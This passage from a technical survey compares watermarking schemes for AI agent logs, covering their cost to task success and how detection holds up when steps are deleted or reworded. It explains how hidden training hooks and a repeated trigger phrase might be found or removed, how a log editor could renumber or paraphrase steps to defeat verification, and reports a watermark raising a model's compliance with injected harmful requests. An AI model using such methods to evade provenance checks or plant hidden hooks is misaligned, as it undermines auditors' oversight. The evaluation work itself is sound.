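| TrajMark, identifier only | 26.7% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| TrajMark, identifier and seals | 26.9% | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| Choice at every eligible read | 18.4% | 36.0% | 4.7% |

TrajMark had no clear effect on success, but the margin of error on the overall difference is roughly 3 percentage points, so a small loss is possible. Agents solved far fewer tasks with the version that changed every read, though the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 mini went from an average of 18 turns per task to 48, which suggests that it kept looking for information that the substituted reads had not returned.

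Zeng and colleagues call this version AgentMark-U because they adapted it from AgentMark. It treats both forms of a read as equally likely, whereas the original AgentMark, by Huang and colleagues, samples from the probabilities the agent states. The poor results of AgentMark-U are therefore not evidence against the original.

The published logs suggest how a substitution can go wrong. SWE-agent's `open` command shows 100 lines of a file and leaves it open for editing, while the `cat` command in the earlier example only prints 40 lines. In another log, the agent opened a source file at line 520, moved to line 500 and edited lines 515 to 527 without naming the file again. If the software had replaced that `open` command with the `cat` version, the agent would not have seen the lines it needed, and its edit could have failed or changed a different file. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that paired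 reads may return different observations.

AgentWM's equivalents could differ in more important ways if a provider ran them:

- **Vendors:** Gmail and Outlook send from different accounts, and the agent may have permission to use only one.
- **Regional addresses:** The choice between a European and an American server can determine where the provider processes a customer's data. Wang and colleagues describe such choices as carrying no semantic information.
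- **Extra steps:** Retrieving a flight confirmation takes time and may cost money.
- **Several calls instead of one:** Copying and then deleting a file requires permission to delete, and leaves two copies if the second step fails.

Wang and colleagues did not measure prices, permissions or the speed of the substitute tools. The 0.28% slowdown they report includes only the time taken to insert the watermark, 9.6 seconds over 1,000 queries. Their quality scores suggest that the segments are not fully interchangeable. As the bias increased from zero to 2 and then 5, the average score of the logs fell from 0.727 to 0.712 and then 0.671. If the segments were equivalent, favouring one more strongly should not make the logs worse.

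The ActHook and TrajMark papers measure task success, the number of turns and the amount of text generated, but not the resources used by the added actions. Most of the hooks use few resources, but one contacts google.com. That request would fail on a closed network and could violate a company's security rules.

### Finding the added actions

Added actions are visible to anyone who reads the log. This is acceptable for TrajMark's seals, since removing them usually triggers an alarm. But ActHook's hooks need to go unnoticed, because someone who finds them can delete them before training.

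Meng and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each action fitted its neighbours. It did best with the standalone hook on MATH, where it flagged 62% of the hook actions but also 17% of the normal ones. After the researchers deleted every flagged action and trained a new model, the AUC was still 0.83, and the model's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.6%. In a second test, they asked the language model to put a removed action back in its original place, because they expected an unnecessary action to be harder to place. On SWE-Smith, this test flagged 80% of the normal actions, a higher share than for either type of hook.

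The secret phrase may be easier to find than the hooks. In the experiments, the same sentence appeared in 5% of the requests (50 of the 1,000 in MATH and 100 of the 2,000 in each of the other datasets). Meng and colleagues checked whether the phrase made requests less fluent or caused them to cluster together, and neither check revealed it. Counting repeated sentences probably would. Someone who deleted the phrase but kept the hooks would break the link between them, and the owner's test would no longer work. A publisher could make the phrase harder to find by using many different ones, but the model would then have fewer examples of each to learn from.

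## What watermarking costs in task performance

A watermark that steers an agent's decisions can make the agent fail tasks it would otherwise have completed. Researchers measure this effect by running the same agent with and without the watermark and comparing success rates, numbers of steps and running times. The clearest drops in performance so far have come from strongly biased watermarks on long tasks. Watermarks that preserve the agent's stated probabilities have not caused a measurable drop.

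### How small errors compound

Suppose a watermark causes a fatal mistake in 2% of decisions. An agent that makes 25 decisions avoids such a mistake with probability 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The watermark therefore ruins about 40% of the tasks the agent would have solved. If each task takes only two decisions, it ruins about 4%.

Agents can often recover from mistakes. If the agent in this example can undo three out of four, only 0.5% of its decisions are fatal and the loss over 25 decisions falls to 12%. Recovering takes extra steps, so some of the lost performance may appear as longer runs instead of failed tasks.

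Any watermark changes the success rate by at most the sum of the average values of d over the task's decisions, where d is the share of probability that the watermark moves from some actions to others at a decision. This share is half the sum of |P′(b) − P(b)| over all actions b, where P and P′ are the action probabilities without and with the watermark. The bound holds because, if a marked and an unmarked agent run side by side, their random draws can be arranged so that they choose differently with probability d while they are in the same situation. Their results can differ only if they choose differently at least once, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the average values of d.

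For small biases, a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is tighter. By Pinsker's inequality, the success rate changes by at most √(D/2), where D is the total divergence over one task in nats. An expected z-score of 4 requires about 8 nats in total. If the verifier pools N tasks, each one needs only 8/N nats, and the success rate changes by at most 2/√N.

| Tasks pooled | Largest possible change in success rate (percentage points) |
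|---|---|
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 1 |

These are worst cases, in which every change of action turns a success into a failure. In practice, many changes are harmless, so measuring the actual loss in task performance requires experiments.

### AgentMark against a biased watermark

Huang and colleagues compared an agent with no watermark, one with a red-green watermark and one with AgentMark. All three used DeepSeek-Chat. The step counts in the table include only successful runs.

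| Test set | Measure | No watermark | Red-green | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | Success rate | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| | Steps | 19.7 | 26.1 | 19.4 |
| ALFWorld, less familiar tasks | Success rate | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| | Steps | 15.9 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| ToolBench | Success rate | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| | Steps | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The next table gives a rough standard error for each difference in success rate, calculated from the number of runs as if all runs were independent. A difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

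| Test set | Runs per version | Red-green: change in points | Standard error | AgentMark: change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 420 | −10.7 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| ALFWorld, less familiar tasks | 402 | −2.3 | 1.4 | +0.7 | 1.2 |
| ToolBench | 450 | −1.4 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 3.3 |

Only the 10.7-point loss from red-green watermarking on the standard ALFWorld tasks is clearly larger than chance would explain. The runs are not fully independent, because each agent attempted the same tasks three times. It is also unclear how many standard tasks there were, since one appendix lists 140 and another lists 100. Neither problem is large enough to explain the loss.

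The breakdown by task type raises a more serious doubt about that figure.

| Standard ALFWorld task | No watermark | Red-green | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp | 97.1% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Put an object somewhere | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean it first | 87.3% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| Cool it first | 89.7% | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Heat it first | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 78.5% | 60.6% | 77.6% |
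| Published average | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| Average with equal weights | 91.0% | 87.8% | 90.3% |

The published averages cannot all come from the same mix of tasks. On any mix where the unwatermarked agent averages 89.5%, the red-green agent must average at least 81.6%. The step counts are inconsistent in a similar way. Both sets of figures would make sense if two-object tasks, the hardest type, made up about 44% of the red-green runs but only about 25% of the unwatermarked ones. If the task types are weighted equally, the red-green loss shrinks to 3.2 points, or roughly 1.6 standard errors.

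The loss also varies by task type. With red-green watermarking, the agent's success rate fell by 17.9 points on two-object tasks and 7.7 on cooling tasks, but rose by 7.1 on cleaning tasks. Some of this variation must be chance, since even AgentMark's rate fell by 5.5 points on heating tasks.

Most of the changes that the red-green watermark made to the agent's decisions were harmless. The watermark raised the hit rate on these tasks from an expected 50% to 71.9%, so it must have changed at least 22% of decisions, or more than four in a 20-step task. Even if it lowered the success rate by 10.7 points, only about one changed decision in 40 would have made the agent fail a task.

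Huang and colleagues also tested AgentMark with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they didn't test a red-green version with that model. With the watermark, the success rate went from 70.6% to 67.8% on the standard ALFWorld tasks, from 71.7% to 72.8% on the less familiar ones, and from 75.6% to 75.8% on ToolBench. The largest of these differences is about 0.9 standard errors.

AgentMark added little running time. With DeepSeek-Chat, the average time per step changed by +0.10 seconds on the standard ALFWorld tasks, −0.18 on the less familiar ones and −1.27 on ToolBench. The number of tokens per step changed by less than 1% on ALFWorld. On ToolBench it fell by 6.25% on average, but the change ranged from −17% to +11% across the six groups of tasks, so this is probably not a real reduction.

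### A second comparison with a newer model

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent and added TRACE. They gave every version the same tasks, three times each. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the results, scoring a solved task as 1, an unclear result as 0.5 and a failure as 0. Using the same model as agent and judge could affect the absolute scores but is less likely to favour one watermark over another.

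| Test set | No watermark | Red-green | AgentMark | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 82.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| ALFWorld, less familiar tasks | 81.3% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| ToolBench | 77.2% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |

The red-green watermark again lowered performance most on the standard ALFWorld tasks, by 8.1 points, or about 2.9 standard errors. These averages do match the results by task type, so this is better evidence of a real loss than the 10.7-point figure. The other two red-green differences could be due to chance. ToolBench tasks took only about two steps, which left few opportunities for errors to compound.

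The same standard ALFWorld tasks also suffered most in both studies. In the second study, the red-green watermark lowered the success rate by 18.7 points on cooling tasks and 13.9 on two-object tasks. Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to decisions with little real choice, where moving probability away from the only sensible action is especially harmful. This is plausible, but their results for single task types are noisy. On the less familiar two-object tasks, the unwatermarked agent succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% for red-green and 54.9% for TRACE, and there is no reason a watermark should help that much.

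Red-green watermarking increased the average length of standard ALFWorld runs from 24.9 to 27.6 steps, and of less familiar ones from 24.8 to 26.3. These averages include failed runs, which makes them more informative than averages over successful runs alone. An average over successful runs can fall because the agent has started failing the longest tasks.

With TRACE, the agent took 23.2 and 24.8 steps, about the same as with no watermark. The totals rise to 34.2 and 36.7 when they include the redundant records that TRACE's second watermark adds to the log. These 11 or 12 extra records per task take up storage and make the log longer to audit, but they do not call any tools.

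Together, the two studies compare AgentMark with an unwatermarked agent nine times, across three models and three test sets. AgentMark scores 0.5 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points if the runs are independent. An average loss of more than about 1.3 points is therefore unlikely, although the loss could be larger for a single model or type of task.

Detecting smaller losses would take much larger experiments. For an agent that normally succeeds 90% of the time, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point loss needs about 3,700 runs per version. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the test would need about 9,400.

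Huang and colleagues used a language model to grade agents on simulated social media, where there is no right answer to check. Marked and unmarked agents received similar grades. However, each simulation contained five of each, so the unmarked agents were also reacting to posts by marked ones. Comparing the two groups could therefore miss an effect that spreads through the whole feed.

### What happens when an agent has to state its probabilities

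AgentMark and TRACE both rely on probabilities that the agent states, and asking for them can change how well the agent performs. To check this, Huang and colleagues ran a version of the agent that chose an action without stating probabilities.

| Test set | Not asked for probabilities | Asked, no watermark | Asked, AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 83.1% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
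| ALFWorld, less familiar tasks | 94.5% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.6% | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Asking the agent to list probabilities did not harm its performance, and may have improved it on the standard ALFWorld tasks, where the 6.4-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that listing probabilities encourages the model to consider its options more carefully. But the agent that was not asked always took the model's preferred action, while the others drew actions at random from the stated probabilities. Random draws can help an agent escape a loop of repeating the same failed move. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

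It also doesn't show whether the stated probabilities match the model's hidden ones. Huang and colleagues treat the near-equal success rates in the last two columns as indirect evidence that they do. This evidence is weak because both agents draw from the same kind of stated probabilities, so their success rates would match even if those probabilities had nothing to do with how the model would otherwise act. The agents that were asked for probabilities succeeded more often than those that weren't, which suggests, if anything, that they behaved differently.

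Consistent answers also don't show that the stated probabilities are accurate, since a model could repeat the same wrong probabilities every time. The probabilities also vary noticeably between runs even when the situation is identical. The divergence noted earlier for the first decision of a repeated task was about 0.07. If that figure is in bits, it is equivalent to rating two options 50/50 in one run and 80/20 in the next.

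A better test would put an agent in the same situation many times without asking it for probabilities, count how often it takes each action, and compare those frequencies with the probabilities it states when asked.

The running-time comparison also leaves out the time the model spends stating probabilities. The unwatermarked agent stated them too, so the figures cover only the time added by the sampler. On ToolBench, the prompt requires the model to write a probability and a set of arguments for every available tool, even though it will use only one. This could add a lot of text when an agent has dozens of tools.

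### SeqWM's minimum probability

An and colleagues also say that their watermark, SeqWM, preserves the agent's usefulness, but the October 2026 text of their paper contains only detection results and no table of task success rates. They ran marked and unmarked agents on the same tasks, so they could have compared success rates.

SeqWM's published settings give a reason to expect some loss of task performance. Before applying its bias, SeqWM raises every stated probability below 0.2 to 0.2. If an agent has many options, the raised probabilities can together outweigh a strong preference once the software rescales all the probabilities.

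Suppose an agent has ten options and gives one of them a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The first step leaves the favourite at 0.91 but raises the other nine to 0.2 each, for a total of 2.71. The favourite's probability is now 0.91/2.71, or about 0.34, so the agent takes its preferred action only about a third of the time, even before the watermark adds any bias.

The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of options, with the remaining 0.09 always divided equally among the rest.

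| Options | Favourite's stated probability | After the minimum, before any bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

If no option has a stated probability above 0.2, the minimum makes them all equally likely and erases the agent's preferences.

For ten options, the change is a divergence of about 1 nat, while SeqWM's formula gives at most 0.06 nats for the bias alone.

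The minimum also makes the watermark easier to detect. More even probabilities give the bias more influence over each choice, and an agent that takes extra steps before finding the right action leaves a longer log. SeqWM's high detection scores may therefore depend partly on worse task performance. Comparing success rates with and without the minimum would show whether they do.

### Text watermarks and tool calls

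Watermarking only an agent's text can also change its actions, because a tool call is made of tokens like any other output. The tool's name and the call's format are usually predictable, but the arguments may not be. Blanco (2026) explains in *Watermarking IA* that the model can be uncertain enough about a search query, file path or recipient for a text watermark to affect which one it chooses.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on September 17, 2026, tested how SynthID-Text, the method behind Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks, affects task performance. The test used a version designed to preserve the model's token probabilities on average. Lasso Security sells products for securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding risks.

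The company tested seven open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered every item once with the watermark and once without, using the same random seed and item order. The company tested tool calls on a part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, that checks whether single calls have the right structure and arguments. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the company repeated the comparison at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

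Six of the seven models made fewer correct tool calls with the watermark. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse with it, at least six would do worse about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the watermark generally reduces correct tool calls.

Lasso Security also counted how often the marked and unmarked versions of a model disagreed, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average score. For Microsoft's Phi-4, they disagreed on 16.8% of tool-call decisions, according to Blanco. Two unwatermarked runs with different seeds would also disagree on some items, and that is the right baseline, because the watermark replaces an ordinary random draw with a keyed one. Lasso Security instead compares the effect with that of changing the temperature, and says that for some models the watermark changed behaviour more.

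The results on refusals are more worrying. The researchers gave the models harmful requests, some with a prompt injection (text designed to override a model's instructions). For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, disagreement between marked and unmarked answers rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. If both figures come from the same test, about 18% of answers changed from refusal to compliance and only 5.5% changed the other way. Random variation in sampling alone would normally produce a more even split.

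A single key could cause such an imbalance even if the watermark preserves probabilities when averaged over all keys. The keyed draw depends on the few preceding tokens, and many refusals begin the same way, so a key that happens to make a common opening less likely could affect many refusals at once. Another key might make the model refuse more often. Lasso Security reports that the effect depends on both the model and the key. According to Blanco, it recommends repeating an agent's safety tests with the exact watermark settings the developer plans to use.

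Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It also cites Google's experiment on live Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. These tests address prose quality, and a reader's rating might not reveal a wrong file path or a missed refusal.

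Some evidence on tool use comes from outside the companies. Huang and colleagues report that running SynthID-Text together with AgentMark preserved task performance. They measured whether agents completed ordinary tasks, whereas the largest changes in Lasso Security's tests involved harmful requests under attack.

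## Detecting the mark when steps are missing from the log

A log may reach the verifier with steps missing because a platform filtered out records, a logging service failed, or someone deleted steps on purpose. The remaining decisions still carry their share of the watermark, but to read it, the verifier has to rebuild the step key that the agent's software used for each one. How much a gap harms detection therefore depends largely on what the step keys are computed from.

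### Losing a step under a round-number key

*Agent Guide* computes each step key from the secret key and the round number. The table shows an invented six-round log in which a ticket-booking agent chooses from six actions and the key favours three of them in each round. The last three columns show what happens if the second record is missing and the verifier numbers the remaining ones from 1 to 5.

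| Round | Action | Keyed subset | Round the verifier assumes | Subset the verifier tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search, pay, cancel | 1 | Search, pay, cancel | Hit |
| 2 | Book | Book, check in, modify | (missing) | | |
| 3 | Pay | Search, pay, modify | 2 | Book, check in, modify | Miss |
| 4 | Modify | Book, modify, cancel | 3 | Search, pay, modify | Hit |
| 5 | Pay | Search, pay, check in | 4 | Book, modify, cancel | Miss |
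| 6 | Check in | Book, check in, cancel | 5 | Search, pay, check in | Hit |

The complete log has six hits out of six. After the loss, the verifier tests the last four decisions against subsets that did not influence them, and two match by chance. The z-score falls from 2.4 to 0.4.

Only the decisions before the first gap are still checked against the right subset. If d steps are missing at random from a log of T steps, on average (T − d)/(d + 1) decisions come before the first gap. For a 100-step log with ten missing steps, that is about eight decisions.

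This problem disappears if the records keep their original round numbers, since the verifier can then see that round 2 is missing. But someone who deletes steps on purpose can also renumber the rest.

### Deriving the key from recent actions

To test a SeqWM log, the verifier takes every run of four consecutive actions. The first three actions determine the keyed subsets, and the verifier checks whether the fourth belongs to them. An and colleagues call this sliding-window detection.

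The complete toy log contains three such windows:

- search, book, pay → modify
- book, pay, modify → pay
- pay, modify, pay → check in

Without the booking step, only two windows remain. The window "pay, modify, pay → check in" is unchanged, so its test is still valid. The other, "search, pay, modify → pay", did not exist in the original log, so it can produce a hit only by chance.

A six-step log is too short to show the advantage of this design. Both kinds of key leave one valid test here, and SeqWM would have had none if the third or fourth step had gone missing instead. But if a 100-step log loses only its second step, a round-number key leaves one valid test out of 99, while SeqWM has 95 valid windows out of 96.

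The number of broken windows also depends on whether the missing steps are consecutive. Losing 30 consecutive steps from the middle of a 100-step log breaks 33 of its 97 windows, while losing 30 steps at random breaks about 74.

### What the deletion theorem guarantees

An and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that deletions can do to the score. With m subsets per decision, a score of S before d deletions is still at least

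S − 4·d·m

afterwards. The proof counts windows. A deleted action belongs to at most four of them, once as the action being checked and three times as part of the history. Each window has m checks, so with SeqWM's eight subsets, one deletion can remove at most 32 hits.

The guarantee is useless once a quarter of the steps are missing. A log of T steps has T − 3 windows, and each deletion can break four of them, so T/4 deletions could break them all. The theorem then guarantees only that the score is at least zero or some negative number, which is true of every score.

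The bound stops guaranteeing detection much sooner, because the verifier needs a score above the chance level. On ToolBench, SeqWM scored only about 217 hits above chance. In the worst case, each deletion removes 32 hits but lowers the number expected by chance by only about four. Eight deletions, or at most about 2% of the scored decisions, could therefore eliminate that excess. An and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not directly guarantee detection after deletions.

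### How much of the signal survives on average

Random deletions rarely do the worst possible damage. If each step goes missing independently with probability r, a window survives only if all four of its actions do, so the excess of hits shrinks by a factor of (1 − r)⁴. The shorter log also reduces chance variation by a factor of √(1 − r), so the z-score shrinks by a factor of about (1 − r)^3.5.

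The table applies this estimate to SeqWM's average z-scores on complete logs.

| Steps deleted | Windows still intact | Expected z-score, ToolBench | Expected z-score, ALFWorld | Expected z-score, OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7.5 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 81% | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 66% | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 41% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 24% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

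SeqWM's p-value threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.3. Detection should therefore be reliable on ToolBench and ALFWorld when 10% of steps are deleted, uncertain at 30%, and close to chance at 50%.

An and colleagues measured detection at the same six deletion rates. They report that it stayed nearly perfect at small rates and then declined gradually, which broadly agrees with the estimate. They also report that detection with *Agent Guide* collapsed after small deletions. But *Agent Guide* had already failed on their complete logs, so deletions could not have reduced its detection much.

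The SeqWM paper credits part of the method's robustness to having eight subsets per decision. This is doubtful, because all eight depend on the same three previous actions, so losing any one of those actions breaks all eight checks. A shorter history would help more. If the key depended on only one previous action, 49% of the windows instead of 24% would survive the deletion of 30% of actions, but the same keys would recur more often.

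To compare several kinds of step key, Rahaman and colleagues re-embedded AgentAnchor's watermark in 50 ALFWorld logs with each kind, then deleted 30% of the steps.

| Step key based on | Steps with the right key after 30% deletion | Logs detected after 30% deletion | Steps with the right key after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged step number | 100% | 43 of 50 | 0% |
| Last action | 71% | 14 of 50 | 100% |
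| Last three actions | 36% | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| Session number and last three observations | 68% | 18 of 50 | 100% |

When every key was correct, the first three designs gave 47 or 48 detections. The key based on three actions, SeqWM's design, did worst after deletion. Its 36% is close to the 34% (0.7³) expected if all three previous actions had to survive. The key based on the round number did best because the deletion left the original numbers in place, but it would fail completely if someone renumbered the steps.

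AgentAnchor's own key, in the last row, also depends on three steps, but the software first sorts each observation into one of only four categories. When a step is missing, the neighbouring observation often has the same category, so the key stays the same.

These results do not measure SeqWM, which uses a different watermark and usually pools many tasks. Rahaman and colleagues separately tested AgentAnchor on logs from marked agents, using 999 wrong keys and a threshold of 0.001, and found that pooling made a large difference.

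| Change to the ALFWorld logs | Single logs detected | Correct identifier from a single log | Correct identifier from a pool of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| 30% of steps deleted at random | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Second half cut off | 33 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 10 of 10 |

Cutting off half the log reduced detection less than deleting 30% of it at random, because the remaining half had no gaps. On WebShop, the 30% deletion lowered detection from 18 to 10 of 30 single logs, and the verifier also returned a wrong identifier for two logs. An incomplete log can therefore lead to a false attribution as well as a missed one.

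### Recovering an identifier from the surviving equations

AgentMark's verifier can recover the identifier from any surviving equations, as long as enough of them are independent. For an 8-bit identifier, eight random equations are enough 29% of the time, twelve 94%, and sixteen more than 99%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether an 8-bit identifier could be recovered from ToolBench logs with missing steps. They deleted each step independently, ran 30 trials per log at each deletion rate, and compared AgentMark's equations with a simpler code that repeats the identifier's bits in order. The simpler code's decoder needed an unbroken copy of all eight bits. AgentMark's equations allowed recovery at much higher deletion rates, and pooling logs helped further, but recovery failed abruptly once too few equations remained.

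Huang and colleagues ran the tests on 25 long trajectories, chosen because each decoded correctly when complete, so AgentMark's success rate started at 100% by design. An average ToolBench task carries fewer than the eight bits needed, so decoding would often fail on a typical task even with a complete log. The test shows how deletion affects logs that start with enough evidence, but it gives little information about how often an ordinary log has enough.

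Each of the 25 selected logs must contain at least eight equations, so pooling them gives at least 200. Even if 90% of the steps went missing, about 20 equations would remain on average, which is usually plenty.

The simulation also assumed that a missing step removes its own equations and leaves the others correct. This is true only if the surviving records still contain the context needed to derive their step keys. In AgentMark's social media version, for example, one missing behaviour would make the verifier derive the wrong keys for the next three decisions and read essentially random bits from them.

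Wrong equations are worse than missing ones because an exact solver cannot detect which equations are wrong, and a single one can change the identifier or leave no solution. A decoder that scores every possible identifier tolerates wrong equations better. When Rahaman and colleagues assigned wrong keys to 30% of the coded steps in AgentAnchor logs, the number of logs in which the best-scoring identifier was correct fell from 48 of 50 to 30. With exact solving, it fell from 17 to 5. Exact solving did poorly even before the corruption because AgentAnchor's individual bits are unreliable, unlike AgentMark's.

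TrajMark avoids most of this problem because its equations depend on filenames. However, if someone deletes the first suitable read of a file, a later one can take its place and give a wrong equation. A missing seal also triggers an alarm, but Zeng and colleagues note that the alarm doesn't show whether the cause was tampering or an ordinary runtime failure.

### What the verifier needs besides the actions

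Even a log with every action may lack information that the test requires.

| System | Step key based on | Other information needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Guide* | Round number | Candidate set |
| SeqWM | Last three actions | Candidate set |
| TRACE, selection channel | Actions recorded for the previous step | Candidate set |
| AgentMark | Shared context, such as the step number, observation and recent history | Candidate set and stated probabilities |
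| AgentAnchor | Session number and last three observations | Candidate set and action probabilities |
| TrajMark, identifier | Filename | None beyond the rules for classifying file reads |

The verifier needs the candidate set because the key selects from it. If the verifier works from a list of five tools when the agent had eight, it will compute the wrong subset. An and colleagues' theorem assumes that the verifier can reconstruct this set for every decision it scores. This is easy on OASIS, where the list of behaviours is fixed, but harder on ALFWorld, where the possible moves change at every step and the verifier needs a saved list or a way to recreate the agent's situation.

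Stated probabilities are harder to recover because an agent may state different ones if asked again, so the platform has to save them when the agent acts. Saving them takes little space, since AgentAnchor's complete records take about 1.2 kilobytes per step, or 60 kilobytes for a 50-step task. But the operator has to decide to keep the probabilities before any dispute arises.

### Deleting observations instead of decisions

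Gao and colleagues report that TRACE's selection channel stays detectable after 70% deletion. The TRACE and SeqWM papers delete different things, so this result is not evidence that the channel withstands more deletion than SeqWM.

SeqWM's tests remove actions from the log, but TRACE's deletion attack removes only observations and leaves every decision in place. TRACE's threat model concerns a reseller who passes off a provider's agent as its own service and controls the logs. Because the reseller needs those logs to justify its bills and the provider has its own record of what the agent did, Gao and colleagues assume that an audit would expose a missing decision. They did not test such an audit.

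Under this rule, a deletion cannot hide the action the verifier is testing. It can only disturb the next step's key, which depends on the records of the step before it. Each step has one or two observation records, so at a deletion rate of r the key stays intact with probability at least (1 − r)². The proven minimum at 70% deletion is therefore 9% of the original signal. For SeqWM, deleting 70% of the actions would leave only 0.8% of the windows intact.

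The table shows results on ToolBench, with 15 runs at each deletion rate. The record-count channel is TRACE's second watermark, a keyed pattern in how many observation records follow each decision.

| Watermark | z-score, complete logs | z-score, 70% deletion | Runs detected at 70% deletion (1% false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, selection channel | 11.34 | 4.06 | 14 of 15 |
| TRACE, record-count channel | 14.34 | Below 2 | 0 of 15 |
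| Red-green | 7.09 | 2.80 | 11 of 15 |
| AgentMark | 15.85 | 8.67 | 15 of 15 |

AgentMark did best, and every bit the verifier read from it was correct, but the success rate for recovering its full identifier fell from 56% on complete logs to 24%. The drop in its z-score suggests that the test was harsher than the attack as defined. Losing 70% of the bits should multiply the score by √0.3, giving 8.68, which is almost exactly the measured value. The detector therefore probably skipped AgentMark decisions that had lost their observations, even though those decisions should have remained in the log.

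Two other features of the test made detection easier. Each run pooled between 118 and 127 trajectories, and the tasks were very short. The record-count score implies that each run contained only about 206 scored decisions, so up to six in ten were the first in their task. For a first decision, TRACE uses a fixed starting value instead of a previous step, so deletions cannot change the key.

Rahaman and colleagues' comparison of step keys is a better guide to the effect of missing decisions, because they deleted whole steps under every design, including one with a key based on the last action, as in TRACE.

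## Detecting the mark when the log has been reworded

A log can contain every step and still fail a watermark test because its wording has changed. A platform might paraphrase the results of tool calls, or a company might rename another developer's tools to match its own. The agent's choices are unchanged, but the verifier can no longer connect them to the secret key.

Most designs compute the step key by hashing the secret key with text from the log. A hash function gives unrelated results for inputs that differ even by a single character, so "You see a mug on the shelf" and "There is a mug on the shelf" produce unrelated step keys. Renaming a tool causes a second problem, because the verifier finds an action in the log that is not in the candidate set.

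Paraphrasing observations does not affect SeqWM or TRACE's selection channel, because their step keys depend only on actions. AgentMark's general design includes the observation in the context, so every paraphrased observation changes a key. Renaming tools causes problems for all three.

### AgentMark's rewording test

Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark on the 134 less familiar ALFWorld tasks, which gave 2,326 steps. At each step, a language model reworded the description of the agent's situation without adding or removing any facts, and DeepSeek-Chat then produced its action probabilities again. Every step used the original history, so a change at one step could not affect later steps.

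The agent chose the same action in only 49% of steps, and the verifier recovered the same bit string in 17% of the steps that carried bits. The average KL divergence between the original and new probabilities was 3.2. If this is in nats, it equals the divergence between being certain of an action and giving it a probability of 4%.

Even 17% may contain little real signal. Steps that carry bits on these tasks hold about two on average, and a random guess at a two-bit string is right 25% of the time. (The chance rate in the experiment was probably lower, because a misread step can also give a string of the wrong length.)

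The test represents a verifier who lacks the original log and has to ask the model for its probabilities again. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* points out that AgentMark's published test script kept the step keys fixed, so the losses came from changes in the stated probabilities. A verifier who also had to derive the keys from reworded observations would do worse. A platform that saved the original probabilities and left observations out of the key would avoid both problems.

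### Pooling wrong equations

Huang and colleagues argue that pooling can compensate for these losses because identifiers are short and agents make many decisions. This would be true if the decoder simply lost the equation from each reworded step, but it usually gets a wrong equation instead.

Suppose, generously, that 17% of the equations are reliable and the rest are random. Each equation is then correct with probability 0.17 + 0.83/2, or 58.5%. With a complete log, sixteen equations would almost always be enough to recover an 8-bit identifier. Under this assumption, the chance that all sixteen are correct is about 1 in 5,000. The chance that they are all consistent with a wrong identifier is about 1 in 260, so when the decoder returned an answer, it would be wrong about 20 times out of 21. Adding more logs would make a correct answer even less likely.

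Pooling could work with a decoder that scores every possible identifier and tolerates errors. With 58.5% of the equations correct, the true identifier would reach an expected z-score of 4 after about 550 equations, or 20 of these ALFWorld tasks. With a complete log, one task would be enough. But if the rewording also changes every step key, all the equations are random and pooling doesn't help.

Gao and colleagues found that wrong equations made AgentMark less likely to recover the identifier from ToolBench logs. Deleting 60% of the observations lowered its success rate from 56% to 46%. Replacing 40% of the logged actions with different ones lowered it to 20%, although 88% of the bits were still correct.

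Renaming tools can be less harmful than replacing actions, because the verifier can recognize an unfamiliar name and skip that step. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* tested AgentMark on renamed ToolBench logs in groups of 20. Renaming reduced the share of groups detected from 97% to 63% with a 16-bit identifier, and from 77% to zero with a 64-bit identifier, for which too few equations remained. Pooling logs is therefore a reasonable way to handle unfamiliar names, provided the identifier is short and the step keys are intact.

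### A reseller who edits the log

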